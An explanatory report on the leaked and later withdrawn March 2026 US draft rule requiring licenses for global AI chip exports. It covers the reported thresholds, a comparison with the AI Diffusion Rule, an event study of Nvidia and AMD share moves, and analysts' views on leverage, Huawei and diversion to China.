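# Market and industry reaction to the March 2026 US draft rule on global AI chip exports

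## What the draft rule said and how it became public

In early March 2026 the US Commerce Department was preparing a rule on exports of AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Under the draft, companies would have needed US permission for virtually all exports of these chips, and foreign buyers with the largest orders would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The public learned of the draft on March 5 from Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), and the department withdrew it on March 13. Over those eight days, shares in the chip makers Nvidia and AMD moved, analysts and former officials commented, and news media in Vietnam, Turkey, South Korea and other countries reported what the rule might mean for domestic buyers. The department never published the text, so the public was reacting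 to press accounts.

### AI accelerators and export licenses

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, performs many calculations in parallel, which suits the arithmetic in AI models. A large model needs far more computing power than one chip can supply, so operators link thousands of chips into a cluster that works as one system. Some operators train their own models on these clusters, while others are cloud providers that rent out computing power from their data centers.

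Press accounts gave the draft's size thresholds in GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, while commentary on earlier rules usually uses H100s, an older one. One GB300 has nearly four times the total processing performance of an H100, so 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 13,200 GB300s, based on figures in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

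An export license is permission from the Commerce Department to ship a controlled product to a given buyer abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department the power to require one. The department can also use that power when an owner sends a controlled item from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from GAO, Congress's auditing office. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and handles license applications.

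How far a license requirement restricts trade depends on whether officials presume approval, presume denial, or judge each application on its facts. Eastland (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, that under the draft the licensing office would have reviewed exports from Nvidia and AMD case by case. Approval would have depended partly on agreements between governments and the amount of computing power each end user wanted. Eastland gave no figures for how long a review would take or how many applications officials expected to approve. Without them, an outsider could not tell whether the system would have been a formality or a barrier.

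License requirements for AI chips also predated the draft rule. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's briefing from two months before the news, explains that the regulations still required a license to export advanced AI chips to every destination. This was because they still contained the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's framework of January 2025. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, but it still enforced licensing for three groups of countries, and for buyers elsewhere whose parent company had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country.

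Those three groups include more than 40 countries. The list in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) has 47 entries, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not Turkey or South Korea. A data center in Vietnam therefore already needed a license for advanced Nvidia chips, and the draft could have changed only the conditions. For a data center in Turkey or South Korea, the license requirement would in practice have been new.

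### What Bloomberg and Reuters reported

Both news organizations described conditions that increased with the number of chips. *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, from the technology news site Tom's Hardware, and *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, later set out the steps described in Bloomberg's report and the coverage that followed it.

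- For up to 1,000 GB300s, officials would have carried out a simple, fast review, and some orders might have been exempt from licensing.
- For more than 1,000, the buyer would have needed preclearance, meaning the Commerce Department's approval before anyone could apply for the license. The buyer would also have had to disclose its business activities, and might have had to admit US officials to the site.
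- For installations above 200,000, owned by one company in one country, the host government would have had to take part and give security promises. The buyer's side would also have owed matching investment.

Matching investment is money that a foreign buyer or its government must invest in US AI infrastructure in proportion to what it spends at home. The reports gave no ratio for the draft, although the United Arab Emirates had earlier accepted a one-to-one ratio.

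The top threshold was high compared with the roughly 25,000 chips, of a type older than the H100, that CSIS says OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The Fudan analysis mentions one plan large enough to reach the threshold, in which the British company Nscale would supply Microsoft with computing capacity from 200,000 GB300s. The threshold counted what one company owned in one country, so a company with that many chips could have stayed under it by spreading them over several countries.

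Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, who had seen a document, published their own report the same day. They described stricter terms for small and medium-sized buyers than Bloomberg had. They wrote that even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have had to agree to use software that prevents them from linking to other chips. The software requirement addresses the risk that a buyer could get around a size limit by placing many small exempt orders and joining the chips into one large cluster. It would also have made the exempt chips a poor choice for anyone who hoped to expand later.

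Alper and Nellis reported that a foreign firm buying up to 100,000 chips would have needed its government to give security assurances to the US government. Saudi Arabia had already given such assurances to obtain advanced chips. US export control officials could also have visited installations of up to 200,000 chips.

By Bloomberg's account, a company planning a data center with 50,000 chips would have had to deal with the Commerce Department, disclose its business and perhaps allow inspections. By Reuters' account, it would also have had to persuade its own government to make promises to Washington, and a company has little control over how long that takes. For the largest buyers, the Reuters version was milder. Alper and Nellis wrote that the United States was considering requiring either investment in US data centers or security guarantees for 200,000 chips or more, while the Fudan analysts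 understood from media reports that a buyer would have to meet both conditions. If Reuters was right, a government that offered good enough security guarantees might have obtained the chips for its companies without any investment.

Both news organizations' accounts may be accurate despite these differences, because the draft went through several versions and each may have been describing a different one, or a different part of the same one. Reuters also gave its thresholds in "chips" without naming a model, so they may not correspond exactly to GB300s. Alper and Nellis are more specific on two other points, reporting that the proposal would not have affected blacklisted countries such as Russia and that the document did not address model weights, the numerical parameters an AI system acquires in training.

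### Comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

An industry source quoted in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) called the draft "diffusion 2.0". The draft resembled the earlier diffusion rule in its worldwide reach, but much less in how it worked.

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the top tier, which consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea, could receive unlimited numbers of chips under a standing exception from licensing. Officials were to presume denial of license applications for arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Most of the world, including Turkey and Vietnam, was in the middle tier and faced fixed limits. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials would have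 presumed approval for a middle-tier country until its imports reached a set allocation, and would then have refused further applications.

A government could double its country's allocation by reaching a security agreement with Washington. Small orders needed no license and did not count against the allocation, and a company that passed a demanding security review could build well beyond it. The table compares these limits with the draft's thresholds. The GB300 figures for the AI Diffusion Rule come from CSIS, and the H100 figures for the draft use the same conversion ratio.

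| Threshold | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule: small order without a license, middle tier | 1,700 | about 450 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: allocation for one middle-tier country through 2027 | about 50,000 | about 13,200 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: approved middle-tier company, end of 2027 | about 320,000 | about 84,400 |
| Draft rule: upper limit for the simple review | about 3,800 | 1,000 |
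| Draft rule: matching investment begins | about 758,000 | 200,000 |

The draft was clearly stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule for the 18 allies. A South Korean company could have bought any number of chips under the AI Diffusion Rule, but under the draft it would have needed preclearance to buy more than 1,000 GB300s. The comparison is less one-sided for a buyer in Turkey. The simple review would have covered orders more than twice as large as the old license-free limit, and neither Reuters nor Tom's Hardware mentions a national cap in the draft. But such a buyer would have lost predictability. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, anyone could calculate how many chips a country had left under its cap, whereas the outcome of a case-by-case review depends on officials and, for big orders, on diplomacy.

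The draft would have asked foreign buyers and their governments for investment. Tom's Hardware points out that the Biden administration's earlier rule had no such demand. That rule tried to keep computing power in the United States by limiting where large operators, including American cloud providers, could put their chips. A US company with a general authorization to build data centers abroad had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the country, and could install no more than 7 percent of them in any one country outside the allied group.

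Companies never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the main compliance date of May 15, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future". The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

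### From regulatory notice to withdrawal

The early 2026 draft was meant to be that replacement. Before a US agency issues a significant rule, it sends the text to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, for review, and other departments can comment. On February 26, OIRA announced on its website that it had received a rule from BIS titled "AI Action Plan Implementation".

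Few people outside trade regulation would have recognized the entry. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the chemical plant security blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted it the next day and quoted the rule's description from the government's published agenda. BIS intended to rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule and to issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. An attentive investor could have learned from this that a replacement was close. Neither the title nor the description mentioned worldwide licensing or investment in the United States, so those terms became public only with the reports of March 5.

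Bloomberg revised its article throughout that day. The third update was timestamped 3:50 a.m. UTC on March 6 (late evening on March 5 in Washington). Bloomberg warned from the start that the rule "could change substantially or be shelved entirely", and Reuters also noted that the terms were not final.

Within hours, there were conflicting accounts of how advanced the draft was. A source told Axios that it was 129 pages long and was the sixth version from BIS. It had needed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature to leave the department, and the results of other departments' reviews were due on Thursday, March 12. An administration official told Axios that it was a "very, very early set of ideas", which is hard to reconcile with a sixth version under formal review. A senior White House official gave a more serious reason to doubt that the rule would take effect, telling Axios that the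 draft did not reflect what President Trump had said on export controls.

The Commerce Department answered the reports on March 5 in a statement on X. It said it was committed to "promoting secure exports of the American tech stack", meaning the chips, software and services that American companies sell together. It denied that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It also acknowledged "ongoing internal government discussions" about turning its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates into formal policy. Both countries had promised to invest in the United States.

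Tom's Hardware considerably overstated the department's statement in a headline saying that the department "confirms harsh new AI export rules". The statement supported the general idea of an export policy modeled on the Gulf agreements, which made the reports of an investment condition somewhat more credible. It contained no thresholds or ratio, and the department did not say whether either news organization had described the draft correctly.

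On March 13, a day after the deadline Axios had reported, the review office updated its website to show that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the rule. "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft," a US official told Reuters.

People who studied the draft later had no more information about it than investors had on March 5. The Fudan analysis, dated March 24, relies on "leaked information" in Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios. It bases its description of the exemption for small orders on existing export regulations and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, and concludes that even research institutions in Europe or Asia might have to let the US government track the location of their chips.

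## How far Nvidia and AMD shares fell, and how much of it was due to the report

Nvidia's share price fell by as much as 2.8 percent during trading on March 5 but closed up 0.16 percent. AMD's closed down 1.3 percent. Both fell by more than 3 percent on Friday, March 6. By Monday, March 9, four days before the Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule, both were back near their March 4 prices. Bloomberg's report very probably caused a good part of the dip during trading on March 5, but the closing prices show little sign of any effect, and the larger falls on March 6 had other likely causes.

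### Prices from March 4 to March 9

In the table, Nvidia's prices come from Stock Alarm, a market data service, and AMD's from TensorWave Stock Dashboard's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc* (2026). Closing levels for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, come from the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 3/5/2026* (2026) and the agency's reports for the next two trading days. Percentages are changes from the previous close.

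| Date | Nvidia close | Nvidia intraday low | AMD close | S&P 500 close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, March 4 | $183.04 (+1.66%) | $180.06 | $202.07 (+5.82%) | 6,869.50 |
| Thursday, March 5 | $183.34 (+0.16%) | $177.88 | $199.45 (−1.30%) | 6,830.71 (−0.56%) |
| Friday, March 6 | $177.82 (−3.01%) | $176.82 | $192.43 (−3.52%) | 6,740.02 (−1.33%) |
| Monday, March 9 | $182.65 (+2.72%) | $175.56 | $202.68 (+5.33%) | 6,795.99 (+0.83%) |

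On March 9 Nvidia closed 39 cents below its March 4 price, and AMD closed 61 cents above its own. The S&P 500 was still 1.1 percent lower than on March 4, so both stocks did slightly better than the market over the three trading days after the report.

At its low on March 5, Nvidia's share price was $5.16 below the previous close, which reduced the company's market value by roughly $125 billion. By the end of the day, the company was worth about $7 billion more than at the previous close. These estimates assume just under 25 billion shares, based on the share price on March 6 and the market value of about $4.4 trillion that IBTimes Australia (2026) reported for that day.

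### Whether the low came after the report

The timestamp on Bloomberg's article is from its third update, almost seven hours after the stock market closed. Asianet News' *US Reportedly Working On Draft Regulations* (2026), an Indian outlet's copy of a story about Bloomberg's report, is timestamped 12:05 a.m. on March 6 in India. That was 1:35 p.m. on March 5 in New York, so Bloomberg must have published its first version before then.

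Newsquawk, a news service for traders, reported under the headline *Nvidia and AMD fall to session troughs* that both shares had dropped to their lowest prices of the session so far after the news. If so, their lowest prices of the whole day must also have come after the report. Newsquawk added that the fall took US equity futures, which are contracts on the future level of share indexes, to their lows as well.

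Some of the 2.8 percent fall was unrelated to the report, however. Nvidia opened on March 5 at $181.17, already 1 percent below the previous close. If it was still trading at about that price when Bloomberg published, it then fell another 1.8 percent. If it instead reached the day's high of $184.06 just before the report, the fall was 3.4 percent. Daily prices do not show which figure is closer, because they do not give the time of the high.

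Press figures for the fall on March 5 ranged from 1.7 to 2.8 percent for Nvidia and from 2 to 3.6 percent for AMD. The figures differ because reporters looked at the prices at different times, so all of them can be correct. *US Chip Export Rules Hit Nvidia, AMD, and AI Crypto Tokens* (Okoth, 2026), timestamped 2:09 p.m. New York time, reported falls of 1.8 percent for Nvidia and 2.2 percent for AMD. *US Reportedly Working On Draft Regulations* (Suresh, 2026) had Nvidia down nearly 2 percent and AMD down more than 3 percent. Nvidia was down 2.8 percent at its low for the day, but it recovered in the afternoon and closed with a small gain.

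A dip of this size was also common for Nvidia in early 2026. On eight of the 30 trading days before March 5, the share traded further below its previous close, according to Stock Alarm. The pattern on January 29 was almost the same as on March 5. Nvidia fell 2.9 percent during the day but closed up 0.5 percent.

### An event study of March 5

Economists often use an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They work out how much the price would normally have changed given the market's move that day, and subtract this from the actual change. The remainder, called the abnormal return, may be due to the news.

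The calculation needs the share's beta, a measure of how strongly it usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise or fall by 2 percent when the market rises or falls by 1 percent. TensorWave Stock Dashboard's *NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) gives a beta of 2.38 for Nvidia, and the same service gives 2.02 for AMD. The formula is:

abnormal return = actual change − (beta × market change)

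On March 5 the S&P 500 fell 0.565 percent. Multiplying that by Nvidia's beta gives an expected fall of 1.34 percent. Nvidia rose 0.16 percent, so its abnormal return was +1.50 percentage points. AMD's expected fall was 1.14 percent and its actual fall was 1.30 percent, so its abnormal return was −0.16 percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation for the following two trading days.

| Date | Nvidia expected | Nvidia actual | Nvidia abnormal | AMD expected | AMD actual | AMD abnormal |
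|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | −1.34 | +0.16 | +1.50 | −1.14 | −1.30 | −0.16 |
| March 6 | −3.16 | −3.01 | +0.15 | −2.68 | −3.52 | −0.84 |
| March 9 | +1.98 | +2.72 | +0.74 | +1.68 | +5.33 | +3.65 |

Nvidia's abnormal return for March 5 was positive and AMD's was close to zero. Lasting damage from the report should have made both clearly negative.

Both figures are meaningful only in comparison with how far the shares move on an ordinary day. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which describes how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. Over the 42 trading days of 2026 up to March 4, the standard deviation of the daily price change was 2.35 percentage points for Nvidia and 4.4 for AMD. AMD's figure drops to 3.5 without February 4, when the share fell 17 percent. Statisticians commonly look for a result of about two standard deviations before they rule out chance,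 so Nvidia's abnormal return would have to be about 4.7 points in either direction, and AMD's nearly 9.

Those thresholds are somewhat too high, because the daily changes used to calculate them include market-wide movements, which the event study removes. If the market accounted for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the thresholds would be about 3.3 points for Nvidia and 6.2 for AMD. The results for March 5 are far below these too.

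Trading volume was also close to normal. About 199 million Nvidia shares traded on March 5, against an average of 185 million over the previous 30 trading days. AMD's volume was 36 million, below its average of 41 million. Suresh noted that the number of messages about Nvidia on Stocktwits, a social network for small investors, was normal too, though their tone had slipped from "extremely bullish" to "bullish" over 24 hours.

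### How far the result depends on the benchmark

The published betas are averages over a longer period and may not fit a day like March 5. Nvidia's abnormal return is positive with any positive beta, because the share rose while the market fell. With a beta of 1, it would still be about +0.7 points. AMD's result is more sensitive to the choice of beta. Its abnormal return would be −0.7 points with a beta of 1 and would reach zero only with a beta of about 2.3.

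The betas probably overstate how far the chip makers should have fallen. The market dropped on March 5 mainly because oil became more expensive, which hurts airlines and delivery companies more directly than it hurts Nvidia. According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), makers of consumer staples lost 2.4 percent and industrial companies 2.2 percent, while the information technology sector gained 0.4 percent. Nvidia did 0.2 percentage points worse than the technology sector, and AMD did 1.7 points worse.

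A narrower comparison is with the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies and fell 1.2 percent. Nvidia did about 1.4 points better than the index and AMD 0.1 points worse. But the index includes both companies, and the report may have pulled down other chip shares too, so subtracting the index's fall could remove part of the report's effect. The S&P 500 has the same problem to a lesser degree, since Newsquawk reported that the two shares dragged down index futures.

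AMD's shares look unaffected on one measure and mildly hurt on another. Even the worst figure, 1.7 points, is smaller than AMD's typical daily move in 2026 of about 2 percent up or down.

### What a one-day test cannot detect

Even with the lower threshold of 3.3 points, the report could have reduced Nvidia's value by nearly $150 billion without the test distinguishing the loss from ordinary variation. For comparison, Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for February 26 reports that Nvidia's shares fell about 5.5 percent that day, after quarterly results that had beaten expectations. The S&P 500 fell about 0.5 percent, which makes Nvidia's abnormal return about −4.2 points. A fall of that size would pass the lower threshold but not the higher one.

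Investors also had reason to react only weakly to the report, even if they thought the rule would be harmful, because a share price reflects both how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. If investors believed that the rule would cut Nvidia's value by 10 percent and had a one-in-five chance of taking effect, the share price should have fallen by 2 percent, which the test could not distinguish from random variation. Bloomberg had warned that officials might shelve the draft, so investors could reasonably have thought the rule unlikely to take effect.

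The event study measures only how far the report changed investors' expectations by the end of the day, so it cannot show that they thought the rule harmless. Some may have already expected new export controls, since the Commerce Department had promised in May 2025 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

A longer window gives slow-moving investors time to react but also lets in more unrelated news. Over the three trading days from March 5 to March 9, abnormal returns totaled about +2.4 points for Nvidia and +2.7 for AMD. Normal variation is larger over three days than over one, at about 4 points for Nvidia and 7.6 for AMD, so we can conclude little from these totals.

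Minute-by-minute prices would be a better test. Comparing the last price before Bloomberg's first headline with the price a few minutes later would exclude most of the day's other news. This would measure the first reaction well but would not show whether that reaction was justified.

### Other causes of the movements on March 5

The war between the United States and Iran dominated trading that day. US crude oil rose more than 8 percent because tankers had almost stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. The Associated Press reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell as much as 1,160 points before closing 784 points lower.

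The war also helps to explain the recovery. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) says that shares rose from their lows late in the afternoon after Reuters reported talks between China and Iran on safe passage for oil and gas. Nvidia rose 3.1 percent from its low to the close, while the Dow gained only about 0.8 percent from its low. Multiplying the Dow's gain by Nvidia's beta gives less than 2 percent, which suggests that something besides the news from the Gulf helped Nvidia. The comparison is rough, because the two lows may have come at different times and the beta is measured against a different index.

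Investors may have decided that the first reaction was too strong. The administration official who played down the draft to Axios might have reassured them. However, the Axios newsletter with the official's remark also gave the S&P 500's closing change, so traders may not have seen the remark before the market closed.

Broadcom's earnings may also have affected Nvidia's and AMD's shares. Broadcom designs custom AI chips and networking equipment, and its shares rose 4.8 percent on March 5 after it reported higher profits than analysts expected and gave a strong forecast for the next quarter. Strong demand for its AI chips suggests that customers are still spending heavily on data centers, which is also good for Nvidia and AMD. If the results lifted Nvidia's price, they could have hidden a fall caused by the report. They could instead have lowered Nvidia's price, because the two companies compete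 for some of the same customers.

Newsquawk listed a separate report that Nvidia had stopped producing H200 chips for China and moved the manufacturing capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of hardware. Investors could have taken this to mean lost sales in China or a better supply of a more profitable product. Iren, a data-center operator, announced the same day that it would buy more than 50,000 Nvidia B300 chips.

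AMD's shares had risen 5.8 percent on March 4, the day before they fell. Kumar (2026), in *Why is AMD stock soaring over 3% today*, attributed that rise to remarks by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, at an investor conference. She had said that demand for its server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI accelerators, "far exceeded" her expectations. Some investors may have sold on March 5 to take their profits, but AMD's price history only weakly supports this. The shares had gained more than 5 percent on eight earlier days since late October 2025, and after five of those days they rose again the next day. After the March 5 fall, they were still 4.5 percent above their March 3 price.

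Other chip makers' shares also fell. Okoth reported Micron down 3.4 percent at 2:09 p.m., more than either Nvidia or AMD, and Suresh mentioned a fall in Intel. Micron makes memory chips, some of which go into AI accelerators, so the draft would have affected it mostly through lower sales by the companies the rule was aimed at, such as Nvidia. Micron's larger fall therefore suggests that something else was also pushing chip shares down.

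Okoth also reported that several cryptocurrencies linked to AI projects, including Bittensor and Render, fell by about 5 percent after the news. This is poor evidence of how investors reacted to the export controls, because the Pentagon also labeled the AI developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" that day, according to the same story.

Newsquawk's evening summary attributed the weakness in Nvidia and AMD to the report, and LPL Research's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026), from the research arm of a US brokerage, linked the report to Thursday's volatile trading in technology shares. These accounts and the order of events in the early afternoon make it plausible that the report, among other influences, briefly lowered the shares by one or two percent.

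Shares reacted similarly to an earlier export-control headline. On December 4, 2025, Reuters reported that senators from both parties had introduced a bill to stop the Trump administration from easing chip export restrictions on China. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) recorded that the chip index then fell to its low for the day, down 1.2 percent, while Nvidia was up 1.6 percent. The comparison is limited because the bill would have preserved existing limits for one country, while the March draft would have added new ones almost everywhere. Still, it shows that Nvidia could rise on a day when export-control news appeared to lower other chip makers' shares.

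### The falls of March 6

Nvidia and AMD shares fell much further on March 6 than they had by the close on March 5. IBTimes Australia reported that analysts attributed much of the pressure on Nvidia to Bloomberg's report about the draft rule. It did not name the analysts, and it also mentioned the conflict in the Middle East and the halt in production of H200 chips for China. It described the day's trading volume of 189 million shares as "well above the average", but the average over the 30 trading days up to March 4 was 185 million.

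The shares could in principle have reacted late, because details of the draft kept appearing after the market closed on March 5. At 10:12 p.m., *Trump Admin Weighs New Export Rules* (Gairola, 2026) relayed Reuters' account, which contained stricter terms for smaller buyers than Bloomberg's. Investors could not trade on those terms during normal market hours until Friday morning.

Other events that day explain the falls better. Michigan Public's *Oil surges to its highest price since 2023, and stocks drop* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the market's losses to oil and a weak jobs report. Employers cut 92,000 more jobs than they created in February, when economists had expected an increase. US crude rose another 12 percent. The combination made investors fear stagflation, a stagnating economy with high inflation, which central banks find hard to fight because lower interest rates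 can make inflation worse.

Bloomberg also reported that Oracle, which runs data centers, and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand a large AI data center in Texas. Sethi (2026), in *Markets Update*, attributed the fall in chip shares to this news. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for the day says that selling of chip shares intensified in the afternoon and that Oracle fell sharply late in the session after the data center report. A canceled expansion could mean fewer orders for AI chips, so it gave investors a direct reason to sell. Neither Briefing.com nor the Associated Press mentioned the draft rule in its account of the day.

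Nvidia's price during the day fits this explanation better than a delayed reaction to the draft. The stock opened 1.9 percent down, after the jobs report. It later climbed to $182.76, 0.3 percent below Thursday's close, before finishing near its low. If investors had studied the export terms overnight and decided to sell, the stock would probably not have recovered almost all of its early loss.

Nvidia shares fell 3.0 percent and AMD shares 3.5 percent on March 6, less than the 3.9 percent drop in the PHLX Semiconductor Index. A rule on AI accelerators should have hurt the two best-known sellers of accelerators more than the average chip company. The event study also found no clear effect, with an abnormal return close to zero for Nvidia and −0.84 percentage points for AMD, both well within normal variation. The draft may have had a small effect that day, but the declines can be explained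 without it.

### The recovery on March 9

Share prices swung widely again on Monday, March 9. The S&P 500 fell by as much as 1.5 percent and then ended 0.8 percent higher, as investors began to hope for a short war (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/9/2026*, 2026). Oil rose to nearly $120 a barrel during the day and then dropped back toward $90.

*Why AMD stock is surging over 2%* (Roshan, 2026) described AMD's rise as part of a rebound across chip companies, with Broadcom up more than 3 percent and Micron about 2 percent. It reported AMD up about 2 percent and Nvidia nearly 1 percent while the market was still open. By the close, AMD had gained 5.3 percent and Nvidia 2.7 percent.

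AMD had also announced new processors for factory automation and robots, and had settled its lawsuits with Adeia, which licenses chip technology, by signing a license agreement. Either could have contributed to AMD's abnormal return of +3.65 points, the largest in the event study. Even this return is within the share's normal variation.

The general market rebound accounts for most of Nvidia's gain that day, because with a beta of 2.38 the stock would have been expected to rise by 2 percent. Some investors may also have thought already that the rule was unlikely to survive, but the draft's withdrawal cannot explain the recovery because the Commerce Department had not yet withdrawn it.

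## What analysts, chip companies and former officials said

Few commentators on the draft rule disputed that the United States should keep its best AI chips away from the Chinese military. The commentators worried more about what else the government would use the licenses for and how long buyers would have to wait. A Wall Street analyst and a former security official both disliked the idea of Washington using chips as a bargaining tool. A financial columnist predicted that delays would send buyers to the Chinese company Huawei, although Huawei probably could not have supplied many of them. Nvidia and AMD did not immediately comment, so their financial filings are the best guide to what they stood to lose.

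### Chips as leverage in trade talks

Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, disliked the idea of tying access to AI to trade negotiations. Saif Khan had a similar concern. He had been a national security official in the Biden administration and now worked at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He told Alper and Nellis that the license requirements were "overly broad" and that the administration might intend them "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

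The investment condition is the strongest evidence for Khan's suspicion. Inspections and monitoring can make smuggling harder, but paying for a US data center doesn't stop a buyer from reselling chips at home. The draft also covered close allies, and Alper and Nellis noted that it would have given the Trump administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investments in the United States.

Officials had been considering this approach since at least May 2025, when BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that they might replace the AI Diffusion Rule with worldwide licensing and agreements between governments, which could help the United States in trade talks. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, said the administration's options included bilateral deals that used chips as leverage.

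Washington had also attached financial terms to earlier licenses. Nvidia told investors in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report dated May 20, that US officials expected at least 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales of its H20 chips to China. The government never published a regulation requiring this. H200 chips bound for China first had to be inspected in the United States, which made them subject to a 25 percent import tariff. Those terms applied to sales to a rival, but the draft would have asked friendly countries for money too.

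This kind of bargaining makes a chip company's sales harder to forecast. A buyer could meet every security condition and still wait for its chips because its government was arguing with Washington about something else.

### Whether buyers would have turned to Huawei

Leverage over chip buyers is weak if they have a good alternative, and Phillips argued in *Analyst*, a column for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., that they did. He wrote that Huawei was expanding its AI chip business around the world during every week a foreign buyer spent waiting for US approval. The headline attributes the argument to an "analyst", who is Phillips himself.

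He gave no figures for how many chips Huawei could supply. His examples of lost sales came from China, where the US government had restricted particular Nvidia and AMD chips, so they are weak evidence of what slower licensing would cost in Turkey or South Korea. He also argued that investors were already pricing in tighter controls, citing declines since the start of the year of about 1.7 percent in Nvidia's shares and nearly 19.4 percent in Qualcomm's. But Nvidia's shares closed slightly higher on the day of Bloomberg's report, and Qualcomm mostly sells chips for phones.

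Huawei's output was too small for a large shift in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives almost the same range for China and counts each B300 as about 3.8 older H100s. The GB300 has the same ratio, so the estimate can be compared with the draft's thresholds. Even at the top of the estimated range, Huawei's output for the year would not have filled one installation of 200,000 GB300s.

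By mid-March many Chinese companies had ordered H200s from Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reveals chip sales in China are about to restart* (2026). The orders suggest that Huawei was not meeting demand even in China.

Huawei's chips were also weaker than Nvidia's. Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Buyers can partly compensate by linking more Huawei chips, but they then need more electricity and networking equipment to do the same work.

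Using Huawei's chips also carried a legal risk. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably used US technology to make them. A cloud provider that hoped to buy from Nvidia later would have had good reason to heed the warning.

The production figures come only from the Institute for Progress, where Khan works. Even if the true number were twice as high, Huawei could have served only a few of the largest projects, which would have faced the longest delays. It could have filled dozens of orders for the equivalent of 1,000 GB300s, but according to Bloomberg, orders of that size would have had a fast review anyway.

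Nvidia warns in its May filing that licensing encourages customers to look for suppliers in China, Europe and Israel. It says export controls have already led some foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors. A gradual shift of this kind could harm Nvidia even if Huawei had few chips to sell in 2026.

### Diversion of chips to China

Khan also told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help the government deal with the diversion of chips to China and make the construction of the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure. Diversion usually means that a company in a third country buys chips legally, then resells or ships them to a buyer who could not have obtained a license.

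Chip makers have limited means of preventing this. Nvidia acknowledges that it has no physical control over its products after a sale and relies on its customers and partners to follow the rules. In its annual report of February 4, 2026, AMD acknowledges that it sells through several layers of distributors and resellers and may not be able to eliminate sales to prohibited users. Under worldwide licensing, officials would have known who was buying each large cluster before it shipped, and could have visited sites to check that the chips were still there. A smuggler could not have avoided the requirement by setting up a company in an exempt country.

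Khan's two comments are compatible. A rule that covers every country closes more smuggling routes, but it also gives officials power over many buyers who pose no risk. A narrower rule could have included the inspections without the investment provisions.

Some technical safeguards, such as the software that would have stopped chips from small exempt orders being linked into clusters, might also have reduced sales. Nvidia warns in its filing that mandatory tracking or throttling features could introduce vulnerabilities and reduce demand. It says that after US lawmakers merely proposed mandatory features, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers. Nvidia denies that the chip has any. The company has a commercial interest in opposing such features, but the episode shows how a security measure can make foreign buyers suspicious.

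### Whether licensing would have been mainly paperwork

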